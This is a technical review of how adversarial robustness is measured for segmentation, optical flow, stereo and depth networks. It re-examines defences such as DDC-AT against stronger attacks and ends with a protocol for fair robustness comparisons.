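In 2020, Xu and colleagues reported that a PSPNet trained with their defence, DDC-AT, kept 33.8% mIoU on VOC under a six-step attack at ε = 0.03. In 2022, Gu and colleagues ran 100 PGD steps on the released model at nearly the same budget and measured 10.51%. Croce and colleagues later measured 0.0% with SEA, their attack ensemble. The model scored about 76% mIoU on unattacked images in both re-tests, so the stronger attack is the most likely reason for the drop from 10.51% to 0.0%.

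Other defended models have lost their reported robustness in the same way, but some have kept a good part of it. Much of the difference comes from how the models were trained.

### How DDC-AT trains a model

Xu and colleagues first tried plain adversarial training, with half of each batch clean and half attacked. Their training attack maximises cross-entropy in three steps of 0.01, starting from the clean image, with a budget of 0.03. On VOC, adversarial training lowered PSPNet's mIoU on clean images from 76.9% to 74.3%, a drop that DDC-AT (dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training) is meant to avoid.

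DDC-AT treats a pixel of a clean image as sensitive if the training attack changes its predicted label, and as stable otherwise. During training, the network has three branches on a shared backbone:

- The main branch learns to label all pixels of attacked images and the stable pixels of clean images.
- The auxiliary branch learns to label the sensitive pixels of clean images.
- The mask branch learns to predict which pixels are sensitive.

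If the attack changes the labels of 30 pixels in a clean 100-pixel image, the main branch should train on the other 70 and the auxiliary branch on those 30. Each branch has its own cross-entropy loss, and training minimises the sum. As the network becomes more robust to the attack, sensitive pixels become stable and move to the main branch. Only the main branch remains after training, so the model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

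Xu and colleagues show that the share of sensitive pixels falls almost to zero during training, and they take this as evidence that their method works as intended. But it also means the three-step attack was by then changing almost no labels, so the network could learn little more from it. On test images, the trained PSPNet's mIoU fell by only 0.4 points under a two-step attack but by 28.1 points under a four-step one.

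### The original evidence

The table gives the mIoU (%) that Xu and colleagues reported for PSPNet on VOC. The transfer attacks use perturbations computed on adversarially trained DeepLabv3 models. Scores for the two defended models are averages over repeated training runs.

| Training | Unattacked | White-box, 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | Transfer, 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
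| Normal | 76.9 | 18.9 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 24.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |
| Plain adversarial | 74.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 | 27.9 | 56.5 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| DDC-AT | 76.0 | 75.6 | 47.9 | 33.8 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 46.1 |

DDC-AT scores higher than plain adversarial training in every column. But the two-step attacks cannot use the full stated budget, because two steps of 0.01 change a colour value by at most 0.02. The 5.9-point lead at six steps is also uncertain, because the standard deviations are 4.0 points for DDC-AT and 3.2 for plain adversarial training.

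Xu and colleagues considered whether six steps were enough. They write that average mIoU changed by no more than 2.5 points with 10 or 20 steps, so they treat the results of long attacks as a lower bound. For DDC-AT, this implies an mIoU of at least 31.3% after 20 steps, but Gu and colleagues measured 19.03% on the released model. Neither group explains the difference. Variation between training runs and the attack's starting point could each account for part of it. Gu and colleagues started from a random point, while Xu and colleagues started from the clean image.

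Xu and colleagues also compared DDC-AT with four earlier defences on Cityscapes, two that train the network on several tasks at once and two that use teacher-student networks. Under the two-step attack, DDC-AT beat the best of them by 2.3 points with PSPNet (50.2% against 47.9%) and by 2.8 points with DeepLabv3. The comparison also used DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and a three-step ℓ2 attack. None of these attacks is a long attack designed for segmentation, so the comparison does not show that any of the five defences was robust.

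### The released model at smaller budgets

Croce and colleagues attacked the released VOC PSPNet at budgets of 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, with 300 iterations for each single attack. The entries are pixel accuracy, then mIoU, both in per cent.

| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 7.1 / 3.9 | 6.5 / 3.5 | 4.5 / 3.2 |
| SegPGD | 3.9 / 2.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 | 2.1 / 1.3 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1.2 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
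| Masked cross-entropy | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SEA | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The model therefore fails at a quarter of the budget it was trained for. Masked cross-entropy alone, without an ensemble, reduces mIoU to 0.3% at 2/255. Under CosPGD, accuracy falls only from 7.1% to 4.5% as the budget quadruples. On its own, this result could suggest that the model retains a little real robustness, but the other attacks show that CosPGD, at least in the version used here, missed more damaging perturbations.

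DDC-AT did have some effect. Halmosi and colleagues ran minimum-norm attacks, which have no fixed budget, and found that normal models resist perturbations below about 0.25 grey levels, while models trained with DDC-AT or SegPGD resist them below about 0.5. They consider the difference insignificant in practice because both thresholds are smaller than one step of an 8-bit colour value.

### Half attacked or all attacked

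Halmosi and colleagues tested 22 defended models with ten attacks per image at 8/255. They used the DDC-AT and plain adversarially trained models that Xu and colleagues had released. They also trained new versions of the plain models, using the same settings but only attacked images for training. The table shows PSPNet's scores in per cent before and after the attacks, with mIoU pooled over the test set.

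| Training attack | Share of attacked images | VOC accuracy | VOC mIoU | Cityscapes accuracy | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.85 → 0.00 | 68.87 → 0.00 | 93.09 → 0.00 | 66.28 → 0.00 |
| DDC-AT | 50% | 91.42 → 0.00 | 67.53 → 0.00 | 92.80 → 0.01 | 63.90 → 0.01 |
| PGD | 50% | 91.23 → 0.51 | 66.73 → 0.06 | 92.52 → 0.03 | 61.85 → 0.04 |
| SegPGD | 50% | 88.19 → 0.19 | 51.59 → 0.02 | 91.77 → 0.01 | 59.71 → 0.01 |
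| PGD | 100% | 79.26 → 39.25 | 24.31 → 5.37 | 83.83 → 51.45 | 32.74 → 16.37 |
| SegPGD | 100% | 79.12 → 46.15 | 23.27 → 5.88 | 83.32 → 69.84 | 31.19 → 20.29 |

PSPNet models trained on half clean images keep at most 0.51% accuracy under the stronger attacks, and DeepLabv3 models keep at most 0.04%. Removing the clean images from training gives both kinds of model some robustness but greatly reduces mIoU on unattacked images. With PGD training, it falls by 42 points on VOC and 29 on Cityscapes.

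The Cityscapes PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images does best, keeping 84% of its unattacked accuracy and 65% of its unattacked mIoU. But its mIoU without an attack is only 31.19%, which would be too low for most uses.

Halmosi and colleagues see this as the trade-off between accuracy and robustness familiar from image classification. They think earlier defences seemed to escape it only because the tests were too weak. But the size of the loss probably depends on the training recipe. Croce and colleagues also trained a PSPNet on attacked images alone, and it scored 68.9% mIoU on unattacked VOC images and 11.2% under SEA at 8/255, both more than twice the scores of the PGD-trained PSPNet in the table. The two groups prepared the images differently and used different attacks, but this is unlikely to explain a 45-point gap on unattacked images. Croce and colleagues trained at 4/255 instead of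 about 8/255, used five attack steps and started from a robust backbone.

Halmosi and colleagues did not test shares of adversarial images between 50% and 100%, so it is unknown whether a small share of clean images would preserve more accuracy without removing the robustness.

### The retrained SegPGD models

The weights of the SegPGD models that Gu and colleagues evaluated were not public, so Halmosi and colleagues used the original code to train new models for this re-test.

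The retrained VOC model has an unattacked mIoU of 51.59%, far below the 75.38% that Gu and colleagues reported for their PSPNet trained with three SegPGD steps. Different test methods explain only part of this gap. The same DDC-AT PSPNet scores about 8 points lower in the tests by Halmosi and colleagues than in those by Gu and colleagues, so a faithful copy should have scored about 67%. The Cityscapes copy is closer to its original, with 59.71% against about 63% when the same correction is applied to the reported 71.01%. Its drop to 0.01% under attack is therefore better evidence against the original method than the VOC result.

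The number of attack steps used in training also limits the re-test. Halmosi and colleagues say that they configured the SegPGD models like their PGD models, which were trained with three attack steps. Gu and colleagues trained their best VOC PSPNet with seven, and it kept 17.03% mIoU under 100 steps of SegPGD. Nobody outside the original group could attack that model, so the figure remains an upper bound that no stronger attack has tested. Croce and colleagues include it in their comparison but warn that it may be too high.

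### An unfinished search

A robustness score can be too high because the attack stopped too early, when more steps guided by the model's gradients would have done more damage. Most of the early DDC-AT scores were too high for this reason. On Cityscapes, Halmosi and colleagues attacked a DDC-AT DeepLabv3 with projected Adam and ordinary cross-entropy, the loss that Xu and colleagues had used. Image-wise mIoU fell from 49.63% to 1.09% after 200 iterations. The model's gradients were therefore informative enough for an attack with more steps and an adaptive step size to break it.

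Weak attacks can also exaggerate the difference between a defended model and a normal one. The entries below are image-wise mIoU (%) for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes, with DAG's perturbations shrunk to fit the budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Normal model | DDC-AT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.18 | 49.63 |
| DAG, step size 0.001 | 5.48 | 45.29 |
| DAG, step size 0.003 | 1.04 | 20.80 |
| PDPGD | 1.48 | 11.22 |
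| Projected Adam, cross-entropy | 1.39 | 1.09 |

With the smaller DAG step size, the DDC-AT model appears to keep 91% of its unattacked score, while the normal model keeps 11%. Under projected Adam, both score close to zero, and the DDC-AT model scores slightly lower. DDC-AT made the model harder to attack with some methods, so a test using only those methods would have shown a large benefit.

### Gradient masking

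More attack steps don't help if a model's gradients are masked. Gu and colleagues warn that weak or unsuitable attacks give a false sense of robustness, citing a 2018 paper on gradient masking by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner.

Adversarial training can cause masking. A network can reduce its loss on attacked images by becoming robust, or by changing its gradients so that the training attack no longer finds damaging perturbations. Gu and colleagues give the example of image classifiers trained with ordinary single-step attacks. Such classifiers can be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, because the attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the perturbation can then reveal the label.

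The original DDC-AT results contain a possible sign of masking. A white-box attack, which uses the model's own gradients, should normally do more damage than a transfer attack, which uses perturbations computed on another model. It does so on the normal PSPNet at every number of steps. But on the DDC-AT PSPNet, the two-step white-box attack left 75.6% mIoU, while the two-step transfer attack left 61.5%. Plain adversarial training shows the same reversal (68.1% against 56.5%), as do both defended DeepLabv3 models on VOC. From four steps onwards, the white-box attack was stronger in all these cases. Xu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal.

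This pattern suggests that the gradients were misleading near the clean image and more useful a few steps away, which could plausibly result from training against a short attack that always starts from the clean image. This gradient masking can't be the main reason for the high scores at six or more steps, because later attacks reduced DDC-AT's score to zero by following its gradients.

Defences that clean the image before it reaches an ordinary model carry a greater risk of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues mention two for segmentation, one based on an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct clean images) and one on a Wiener filter (a classical method of removing noise). Both had been tested only against attacks with limited budgets, and stronger attacks have broken similar defences for image classifiers. SEA would not reliably test such defences because it has no gradient-free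 attack.

### Training against a weak attack

Adversarial training can also leave a model with almost no robustness if the training attack is too weak. The model then withstands a similar attack in testing but fails against any stronger one. Gu and colleagues say this is why fast single-step training methods from image classification work poorly for segmentation. A single step fools too few pixels for the model to learn much from it.

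Croce and colleagues varied the strength of adversarial training for a UPerNet on VOC, always with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 0.01. Adversarial training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much compute as normal training. The relative compute figures in the table are calculated from this ratio and exclude backbone pre-training. The scores are pixel accuracy, then mIoU, both in per cent.

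| Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Epochs | Relative cost | Unattacked | SEA at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 1 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 2 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 6 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 1 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 2 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 |

Increasing the number of attack steps from two to five raises accuracy at 4/255 from 2.6% to 86.7%. Two steps of 0.01 can cover 0.02, which exceeds the budget of 0.0157, so the two-step model's failure is not due to steps too small to reach the edge of the budget.

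Two attack steps can be enough if training runs for 300 epochs or starts from a robust backbone. Either change gives almost the same accuracy at this budget as using five steps, although the five-step model is much more robust at 8/255. On ADE20K, two-step training from an ordinary backbone fails even after 128 epochs. According to Croce and colleagues, 50 epochs of two-step training are enough to produce a robust ImageNet classifier, so settings from classification may not carry over to segmentation.

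The failed model has the highest scores in the table on clean images. DDC-AT's mIoU on clean images is also close to that of a normal model, which Xu and colleagues counted among its strengths. High clean scores are a reason to test an adversarially trained model with a much stronger attack than the one used in training. They do not prove that the training failed, since the robust models also lose only a little on clean VOC images.

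DDC-AT combined three attack steps with an ordinary backbone and half-clean batches, and it isn't clear how much each contributed to its failure. The results of Halmosi and colleagues show that removing the clean half is enough to give plain adversarial training some robustness. This is not always enough, since Croce and colleagues trained their UPerNets on attacked images only and the two-step one still failed.

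### Starting from a robust backbone

Croce and colleagues call their method PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training). It has three steps:

1. Take an ImageNet classifier that has already had adversarial training at 4/255.
2. Use its weights for the backbone of the segmentation model, and start the rest of the network from random weights.
3. Train the whole model on images attacked by PGD with cross-entropy at 4/255.

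The only change from ordinary adversarial training is the initial backbone weights. A normal ConvNeXt-T classifier has 80.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet images but 0.0% under attack at 4/255. The robust version has 72.7% on clean images and 49.5% under the same attack. Starting from the robust version gives segmentation training features that already withstand perturbations.

The table shows the effect with five attack steps and equal training lengths. Each entry gives mIoU (%) with an ordinary backbone, then with a robust one. The attacked scores use SEA.

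| Model | Unattacked | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, VOC | 73.1 → 75.2 | 59.0 → 64.9 | 28.2 → 34.6 |
| Larger UPerNet, VOC | 74.6 → 76.6 | 61.6 → 66.0 | 30.5 → 36.4 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | 26.1 → 31.7 | 12.8 → 17.2 | 3.3 → 4.9 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 26.8 → 28.7 | 11.1 → 14.9 | 3.1 → 5.4 |

The robust backbone improves every score, including those on unattacked images, and shortens training. On VOC, 50 epochs from a robust backbone roughly match 300 from an ordinary one, so Croce and colleagues report up to six times less training time. This saving depends on having a robust classifier that is already trained. Several are public, but a group that needs a new architecture would have to train its own.

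Croce and colleagues write that their robust models lose little clean performance. This is true on VOC, where a normally trained UPerNet has 77.2% mIoU and the robust one 75.2%, but on ADE20K, mIoU falls from 41.1% to 31.7%, a loss of almost a quarter. The robust ADE20K model has only 4.9% mIoU at 8/255, so its robustness is largely limited to budgets near 4/255.

Robustness also depends on the backbone and architecture. On VOC at 4/255, the PSPNet of Croce and colleagues keeps 47.7% mIoU with a robust ResNet-50 backbone, which has 35.0% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images. Their UPerNet keeps 64.9% with the stronger ConvNeXt-T backbone.

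Halmosi and colleagues' ten attacks reduced the robust VOC UPerNet to almost the same pixel accuracy at 8/255 as SEA had, so its robustness by that measure has held up in an independent test. Its image-wise mIoU was much lower, perhaps partly because the model is less robust on small objects than on large ones.

### Transfer attacks as a check

If a transfer attack, which doesn't use the target's gradients, lowers a model's score more than a white-box attack at the same budget, the white-box score overstates the model's robustness. Gu and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on two DeepLabv3 models for VOC, each trained with three attack steps. They computed the transferred perturbations on an adversarially trained PSPNet. Scores are mIoU in per cent.

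| Target's training | White-box PGD100 | Transferred PGD100 | Transferred SegPGD100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | 10.98 | 14.87 | 11.94 |
| SegPGD | 18.24 | 16.94 | 13.43 |

Both transfer attacks lower the SegPGD-trained model's mIoU more than PGD100 does with the model's own gradients, so its robust mIoU is at most 13.43%, not 18.24%. Gu and colleagues cite the white-box scores as evidence that their training beats DDC-AT by a large margin, 7.3 points. The lead falls to 2.5 points when the models are compared on their lowest known scores.

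The result doesn't show whether masking or an unfinished search made the white-box score too high. A longer white-box attack with a better loss could help distinguish the two. A score well below 13.43% would show that the gradients were usable and PGD100 had stopped too early. If the score stayed above 13.43%, masking would be more likely.

A model can pass this check and still have no robustness. The DDC-AT DeepLabv3 passed because white-box PGD100 did more damage than either transfer attack, yet the attacks of Halmosi and colleagues reduced the released DDC-AT DeepLabv3 for VOC to 0.00% mIoU. PGD100 and the transferred perturbations had both missed most of the possible damage.

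The choice of source model largely determines how demanding a transfer test is. When Croce and colleagues tested their robust ADE20K Segmenter, perturbations transferred from a normally trained model at 12/255 revealed almost no weakness, lowering accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.3%. Those from an adversarially trained model lowered it to 57.4%, and SEA lowered it to 8.9%.

Results also depend on the transfer method. Gu and colleagues note that early studies found perturbations to transfer poorly between segmentation networks or between image scales, which led to the belief that these networks are inherently resistant to transfer attacks. In a 2021 paper, they proposed a way to improve transfer and showed that transfer attacks are feasible.

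## Optical flow, disparity and depth

A segmentation model gives each pixel a label that is either right or wrong, while other dense prediction models return a quantity. An optical flow model takes two consecutive video frames and gives each pixel a motion vector (u, v), its horizontal and vertical shift in pixels. A stereo model compares a left and a right image and returns each point's disparity, the horizontal shift between the two views. A depth model returns a distance, often from a single image.

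### Errors without a ceiling

The usual error for flow is the end-point error (EPE), the distance between the predicted vector and a reference vector (u′, v′):

EPE = √( (u − u′)² + (v − v′)² )

If a model predicts a flow of (3, 4) for a pixel that does not move, the end-point error (EPE) is 5 pixels. The average end-point error (AEE) is the mean EPE over all pixels.

An attack that corrupts the predictions at 1% of pixels can lower pixel accuracy by at most one percentage point, but it can raise the AEE without limit. If 99 pixels are each off by 1 and the last is off by 401, the AEE is 5, the same as if all 100 were off by 5. The median error, or the share of pixels with errors above some threshold, would differ between the two cases.

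SegPGD and masked cross-entropy depend on which pixels are already misclassified, but optical flow has no built-in division between correct and incorrect pixels. An error threshold could create one, though the choice of threshold would be arbitrary.

The error an attack maximises determines whether it wastes effort on pixels that are already badly wrong. The gradient of the endpoint error (EPE) with respect to the predicted vector has length 1 whatever the size of the error, so a pixel that is off by 50 gets the same weight as one that is off by 0.5. The gradient of the squared error grows in proportion to the error, so the first pixel gets 100 times the weight of the second. An untargeted attack on squared error therefore favours the pixels that are already worst, much as cross-entropy does in segmentation.

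Optical flow, disparity and depth are scored by error, so higher scores mean more damage. The bound is therefore the reverse of the one for segmentation accuracy, and the error after an attack is a lower bound on the worst error possible within the budget.

### FGSM and PGD on two frames

FGSM and PGD work as before, except that the loss is a distance and the gradient covers both input images. An untargeted attack increases the distance from the true flow. If the reference is the model's own clean prediction instead, the distance starts at zero, where the gradient of squared error is zero and the gradient of the EPE is undefined. FGSM then has no direction to follow, and PGD depends on its random start to move away from that point.

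A targeted attack reduces the distance between the predicted flow and a chosen target, usually zero flow, which means that nothing moves. A distance of zero means complete success, and a few extreme vectors in the prediction make the attack look weaker rather than stronger. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that targeted attacks also need no ground truth, which many benchmarks withhold for their test images.

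Using zero flow as the target makes attacks easier to compare, but it measures only how easily an attacker can erase motion. The resulting error may be far smaller than the largest error the budget allows. A classification attacker can try every wrong class and keep the worst result, but nobody can try every possible flow field. The zero-flow target also requires no change at pixels that are already still.

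### CosPGD with continuous outputs

For flow, Agnihotri and colleagues apply a softmax to both the predicted vector and the reference vector, and call the results P and T here. CosPGD then multiplies each pixel's loss by

cos(P, T) in an untargeted attack

1 − cos(P, T) in a targeted attack

The untargeted weight favours pixels still close to the truth, and the targeted weight favours pixels still far from the target. With zero flow as the target, T is (0.5, 0.5), and the formula gives these weights:

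| Predicted flow | Distance from zero flow | Softmax | Targeted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.73, 0.27) | 0.09 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.29 |
| (50, 0) | 50 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.29 |
| (50, 50) | 70.7 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0 |

As the last row shows, a pixel with equal horizontal and vertical motion wrongly gets no weight, however fast it moves, because the softmax of two numbers depends only on their difference.

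The problem is worse for disparity and depth, because the softmax of a single number is always 1. The untargeted weight is then 1 everywhere, which turns CosPGD into ordinary PGD, and the targeted weight is 0 everywhere, which leaves no gradient. At least for models with one output per pixel, CosPGD would need a different normalisation from the published one, although Agnihotri and colleagues name disparity among the tasks it suits.

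Few pixels in a real scene have exactly equal motion in both directions, and the weighting did help in their flow experiments. They attacked RAFT, a network that repeatedly refines its flow estimate, on KITTI 2015 (driving scenes) and Sintel (an animated film). The target was zero flow, with ε of about 8/255, α = 0.01 and up to 40 steps.

CosPGD ended closer to the zero-flow target than PGD on both datasets. On the "final" version of Sintel, it reduced the average distance from the target to 1.55 pixels. On KITTI, 40 steps of CosPGD left more pixels very close to zero flow than 40 steps of PGD, and the largest remaining distances were much smaller. In one driving scene, the predicted flow still showed much of a moving car's shape after 5 steps of PGD and a tree trunk after 40. CosPGD had already distorted the car after 5 steps, and after 40 the model predicted almost no motion anywhere.

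Both attacks had the same budget and number of steps, so the weighting probably caused the difference. But the step size came from segmentation experiments by Gu and colleagues, and PGD might do better on flow with a different step size.

### PCFA and its budget

Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, introduced the Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack (PCFA), which limits the Euclidean norm of the perturbation:

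minimise over δ: AEE( f(x + δ), t )

subject to: ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₂ · √(2IC), and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here x is the pair of frames, t is the target flow, I is the number of pixels in a frame and C is the number of colour channels. The two frames contain 2IC colour values, so ε₂ limits the root-mean-square change per value and is comparable across image sizes.

Their main budget, ε₂ = 0.005, is a root-mean-square change of about 1.3 grey levels per colour value. For two KITTI frames of 1242 by 375 pixels, it allows a total L2 norm of 8.4, enough to turn about 23 pixels from black to white if the others stay unchanged.

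PCFA adds a large penalty to the loss whenever the perturbation exceeds the limit, then minimises the sum with 20 steps of L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients. To keep colours valid, it writes each attacked value as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimises w, which can be any real number. With this substitution, the attack left RAFT's predicted flow 3.54 pixels from zero on average, compared with 3.76 when it clipped the colours instead.

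The choice of loss mattered more. The table shows results for RAFT on the KITTI test set at ε₂ = 0.005, all with clipping. The last column is the average change from the clean prediction, which Schmalfuss and colleagues report in their supplement. Both distances are in pixels.

| Target | Loss | Distance to target | Change from clean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero flow | AEE | 3.76 | 29.12 |
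| Zero flow | Squared error | 10.51 | 22.96 |
| Zero flow | Cosine similarity | 32.37 | 0.00 |
| Reversed flow | AEE | 22.48 | 44.11 |
| Reversed flow | Cosine similarity | 129.44 | 81.35 |

Cosine similarity compares only directions, and a zero vector has no direction, so this loss leaves the flow unchanged. Its 32.37 pixels must therefore be the average motion that RAFT predicts without an attack. The best version of PCFA removes 89% of that motion.

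The last row is harder to interpret. Schmalfuss and colleagues count this attack as a failure because the flow ended much further from the target than it began. But the attack also changed RAFT's output almost three times as much as the zero-flow attack did. A few enormous vectors could account for much of that average change, but if the perturbations kept to the budget, the zero-flow result is not the most damage that this budget allows.

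A universal perturbation, which the attacker computes once and adds to every frame pair, is much less effective. At the same budget, the strongest one left RAFT's flow 28.53 pixels from zero. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) similarly concluded in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* that an attacker with access to the input images and the model's weights can steer the flow towards any output, but that the networks resist universal attacks.

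### Separating accuracy from robustness

Schmalfuss and colleagues propose two scores for attacks within a given budget. Attack strength is the AEE between the attacked flow and the target. Adversarial robustness is the AEE between the attacked flow and the clean prediction, so a lower value means a more robust model.

They leave the true flow out of both scores because comparing with it would mix robustness with accuracy, and because the altered frames may have a different true flow, which is unknown. The second reason is more convincing for large visible changes than for a change of one grey level, which does not alter the motion in the scene.

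Robustness measured as the change in a network's prediction under attack needs to be reported with an accuracy score. Suppose the true motion is 10 pixels. One network predicts 10 and an attack reduces this to 6, while another predicts 4 and an attack reduces it to 3. The second network looks four times as robust because its prediction changes by 1 pixel instead of 4, but its error under attack is 7 pixels, compared with 4 for the first network.

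Schmalfuss and colleagues ranked five networks on accuracy and on robustness to a zero-flow attack. RAFT and GMA, a related network, were accurate but not robust. SpyNet, an older network that estimates flow from coarse to fine, was the most robust and the least accurate. FlowNet2 and PWCNet were in between. The researchers interpreted this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

The zero-flow target probably exaggerates SpyNet's lead. An attack that erases all predicted motion changes the prediction by exactly that motion, so the change is small for a network that predicts small motions. The motion each network predicts on clean KITTI images can be roughly estimated by adding the motion left after a universal attack to the change the attack causes. For RAFT the estimate is 32.1 pixels, close to the true 32.4.

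| Network | Estimated clean motion | Left after PCFA | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | 16.4 | 4.54 | 28% |
| PWCNet | 22.0 | 4.28 | 19% |
| FlowNet2 | 23.8 | 3.22 | 14% |
| GMA | 31.0 | 3.59 | 12% |
| RAFT | 32.1 | 3.76 | 12% |

SpyNet appears to predict only half as much motion as RAFT, which limits how far a zero-flow attack can move its output. SpyNet still keeps the largest share of its predicted motion under attack, so the choice of target doesn't fully explain the ranking.

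*FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) tested far more models, using 57 sets of trained weights on three datasets, under nine attacks and 23 common corruptions such as noise. It consistently found that the methods with the best benchmark accuracy were unreliable. This supports the earlier ranking, but the evidence isn't independent because Schmalfuss and Bruhn took part in both studies. *RobustSpring*, a benchmark for flow, stereo and scene flow (motion in three dimensions), applies 20 corruptions but no worst-case perturbation, so its scores can't replace the results of an attack.

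### Step counts, budgets and rankings for flow

Attacks on flow networks also get stronger with more steps, as in CosPGD's results between 5 and 40 steps. The comparison between PCFA and iterative FGSM is less clear, because Schmalfuss and colleagues gave iterative FGSM ten steps of ε/10. A colour value can then reach the limit of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. This leaves no steps for revising the perturbation, and in segmentation those revisions account for most of the attack's effect.

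PCFA also used more computation. Schmalfuss and colleagues count 200 backward passes per frame pair, 10 for each of its 20 steps, while iterative FGSM used 10 to 25. PCFA came closer to zero flow on all five networks at every budget from 0.0005 to 0.05. But from 0.01 upwards, both attacks changed the clean prediction by similar amounts, so PCFA's advantage there was in getting closer to the target. A longer PGD run might have reduced that advantage.

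The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of flow networks, as it does in segmentation. The entries show the average change in flow, in pixels, under two universal attacks, PCFA and a coloured circular patch 102 pixels wide from earlier work by Ranjan and colleagues.

| Network | Patch | PCFA |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 0.76 | 3.52 |
| GMA | 0.95 | 3.81 |
| FlowNet2 | 0.99 | 3.29 |
| PWCNet | 1.37 | 2.99 |
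| SpyNet | 1.38 | 2.25 |

RAFT looks the most robust against the patch and SpyNet the least, but under PCFA SpyNet is the most robust and RAFT is second to last. The patch probably did not have a smaller budget, since Schmalfuss and colleagues estimate its average colour change over the whole frame at 0.4% to 4%, compared with 0.5% for PCFA. The paper lists KITTI as the training data for these perturbations but the supplement lists Sintel, so the sizes of the gaps are somewhat uncertain.

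PCFA and CosPGD scores are not comparable. A maximum-norm budget of 8/255 allows a root-mean-square change of up to 0.031, six times PCFA's main budget.

The CosPGD and PCFA experiments used normally trained networks, so they can't show whether an adversarially trained flow network would look robust after 10 attack steps but fail after 100, as several segmentation models did.

### Stereo and depth

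For stereo, how strong an attack appears can depend on whether error is measured in disparity or depth. Depth equals a camera constant divided by disparity. With a constant of 400, a one-pixel error that lowers disparity from 40 to 39 pixels moves a point from 10 to 10.3 metres, while one that lowers it from 4 to 3 moves a point from 100 to 133 metres. An attack scored in metres would therefore concentrate on distant points.

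Adversarial training can also fail more visibly here than in segmentation. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes training three stereo networks against patches made with 20 PGD steps of size 0.003. Two of them, PSMNet and RAFT-Stereo, began to produce unusable predictions, and a learning rate ten times smaller did not fix this. The third, Mocha, stayed accurate on clean images but remained vulnerable to patterns that a different attack had found earlier.

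The training attack may have been too weak to protect Mocha. The attack's 20 steps of 0.003 change a value by at most 0.06, or about 15 grey levels, if colours run from 0 to 1, whereas a printed patch can have any colour.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) evaluates a defence for single-image depth estimation on 648 indoor images from NYU-V2. The attack is PGD with ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 10 steps, and it maximises the absolute difference between predicted and true depth. The steps can cover 2.5 times the budget, which is enough for the perturbation to reach the limit ε. Ten steps may still be too few, as they were by a wide margin for some defended segmentation models. Running the depth attack for 100 steps would show whether it has the same problem.

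## A protocol for comparing robustness numbers

A robustness score depends on the model, the attack and the way of counting pixels, so a fair comparison of models or attacks varies only the one being compared and keeps the other two factors fixed.

A comparison of models should use the same set of attacks on all of them, as strong as the available computing time allows. Each model's score under attack is an upper bound on its worst-case score, and stronger attacks tighten that bound. A comparison of attacks should use the same models and the same number of forward-backward passes per image. Most attacks do more damage with more passes, so an attack given 900 passes may beat one given 300 only because of the extra computation.

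### The procedure

1. State ε in grey levels of the original, unnormalised image, and measure the finished perturbation to confirm it. A mistake in the colour scale can change the real budget several times over without causing an error message.

2. Test at several values of ε, including one at which the model fails. A single budget may be too small or too large to separate two models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, attacked the segmentation models at 8/255. Almost all of them failed completely, so the scores could not show whether robustness was related to clean performance. A budget at which the score falls close to zero also confirms that the attack works on this model.

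3. Use the same checkpoint, image size, crop and pixel mask throughout, and reproduce the published clean score before running any attack. If the clean scores differ by several points, the attacked scores are not comparable either.

4. Give every attack the same optimiser and the same tuning effort. A better optimiser for one loss can reverse the ranking of two losses. Tune on images outside the test set, so that the settings don't exploit peculiarities of the test images. Matyasko and colleagues chose the schedule for their attack on held-out images and then kept it for every model, dataset and budget.

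5. Double the number of steps until the score settles, for example until a doubling lowers it by less than half a point. Do this for each model separately, because a step count that breaks one model may be far too low for another. Runs of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps take 775 passes per image in total, less than twice as many as the last run alone. A sample of 50 images should usually be enough to choose the number.

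6. Finish with an ensemble of attacks that use different losses. A settled score shows only that one attack has stopped improving, and another loss may still find more damage.

7. Report the score per image as well as pooled over the test set. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, mIoU, mean class accuracy and pixel accuracy correlate strongly, which the benchmark gives as its reason for analysing mIoU alone. That finding does not cover image-wise mIoU, which can rank robust models very differently.

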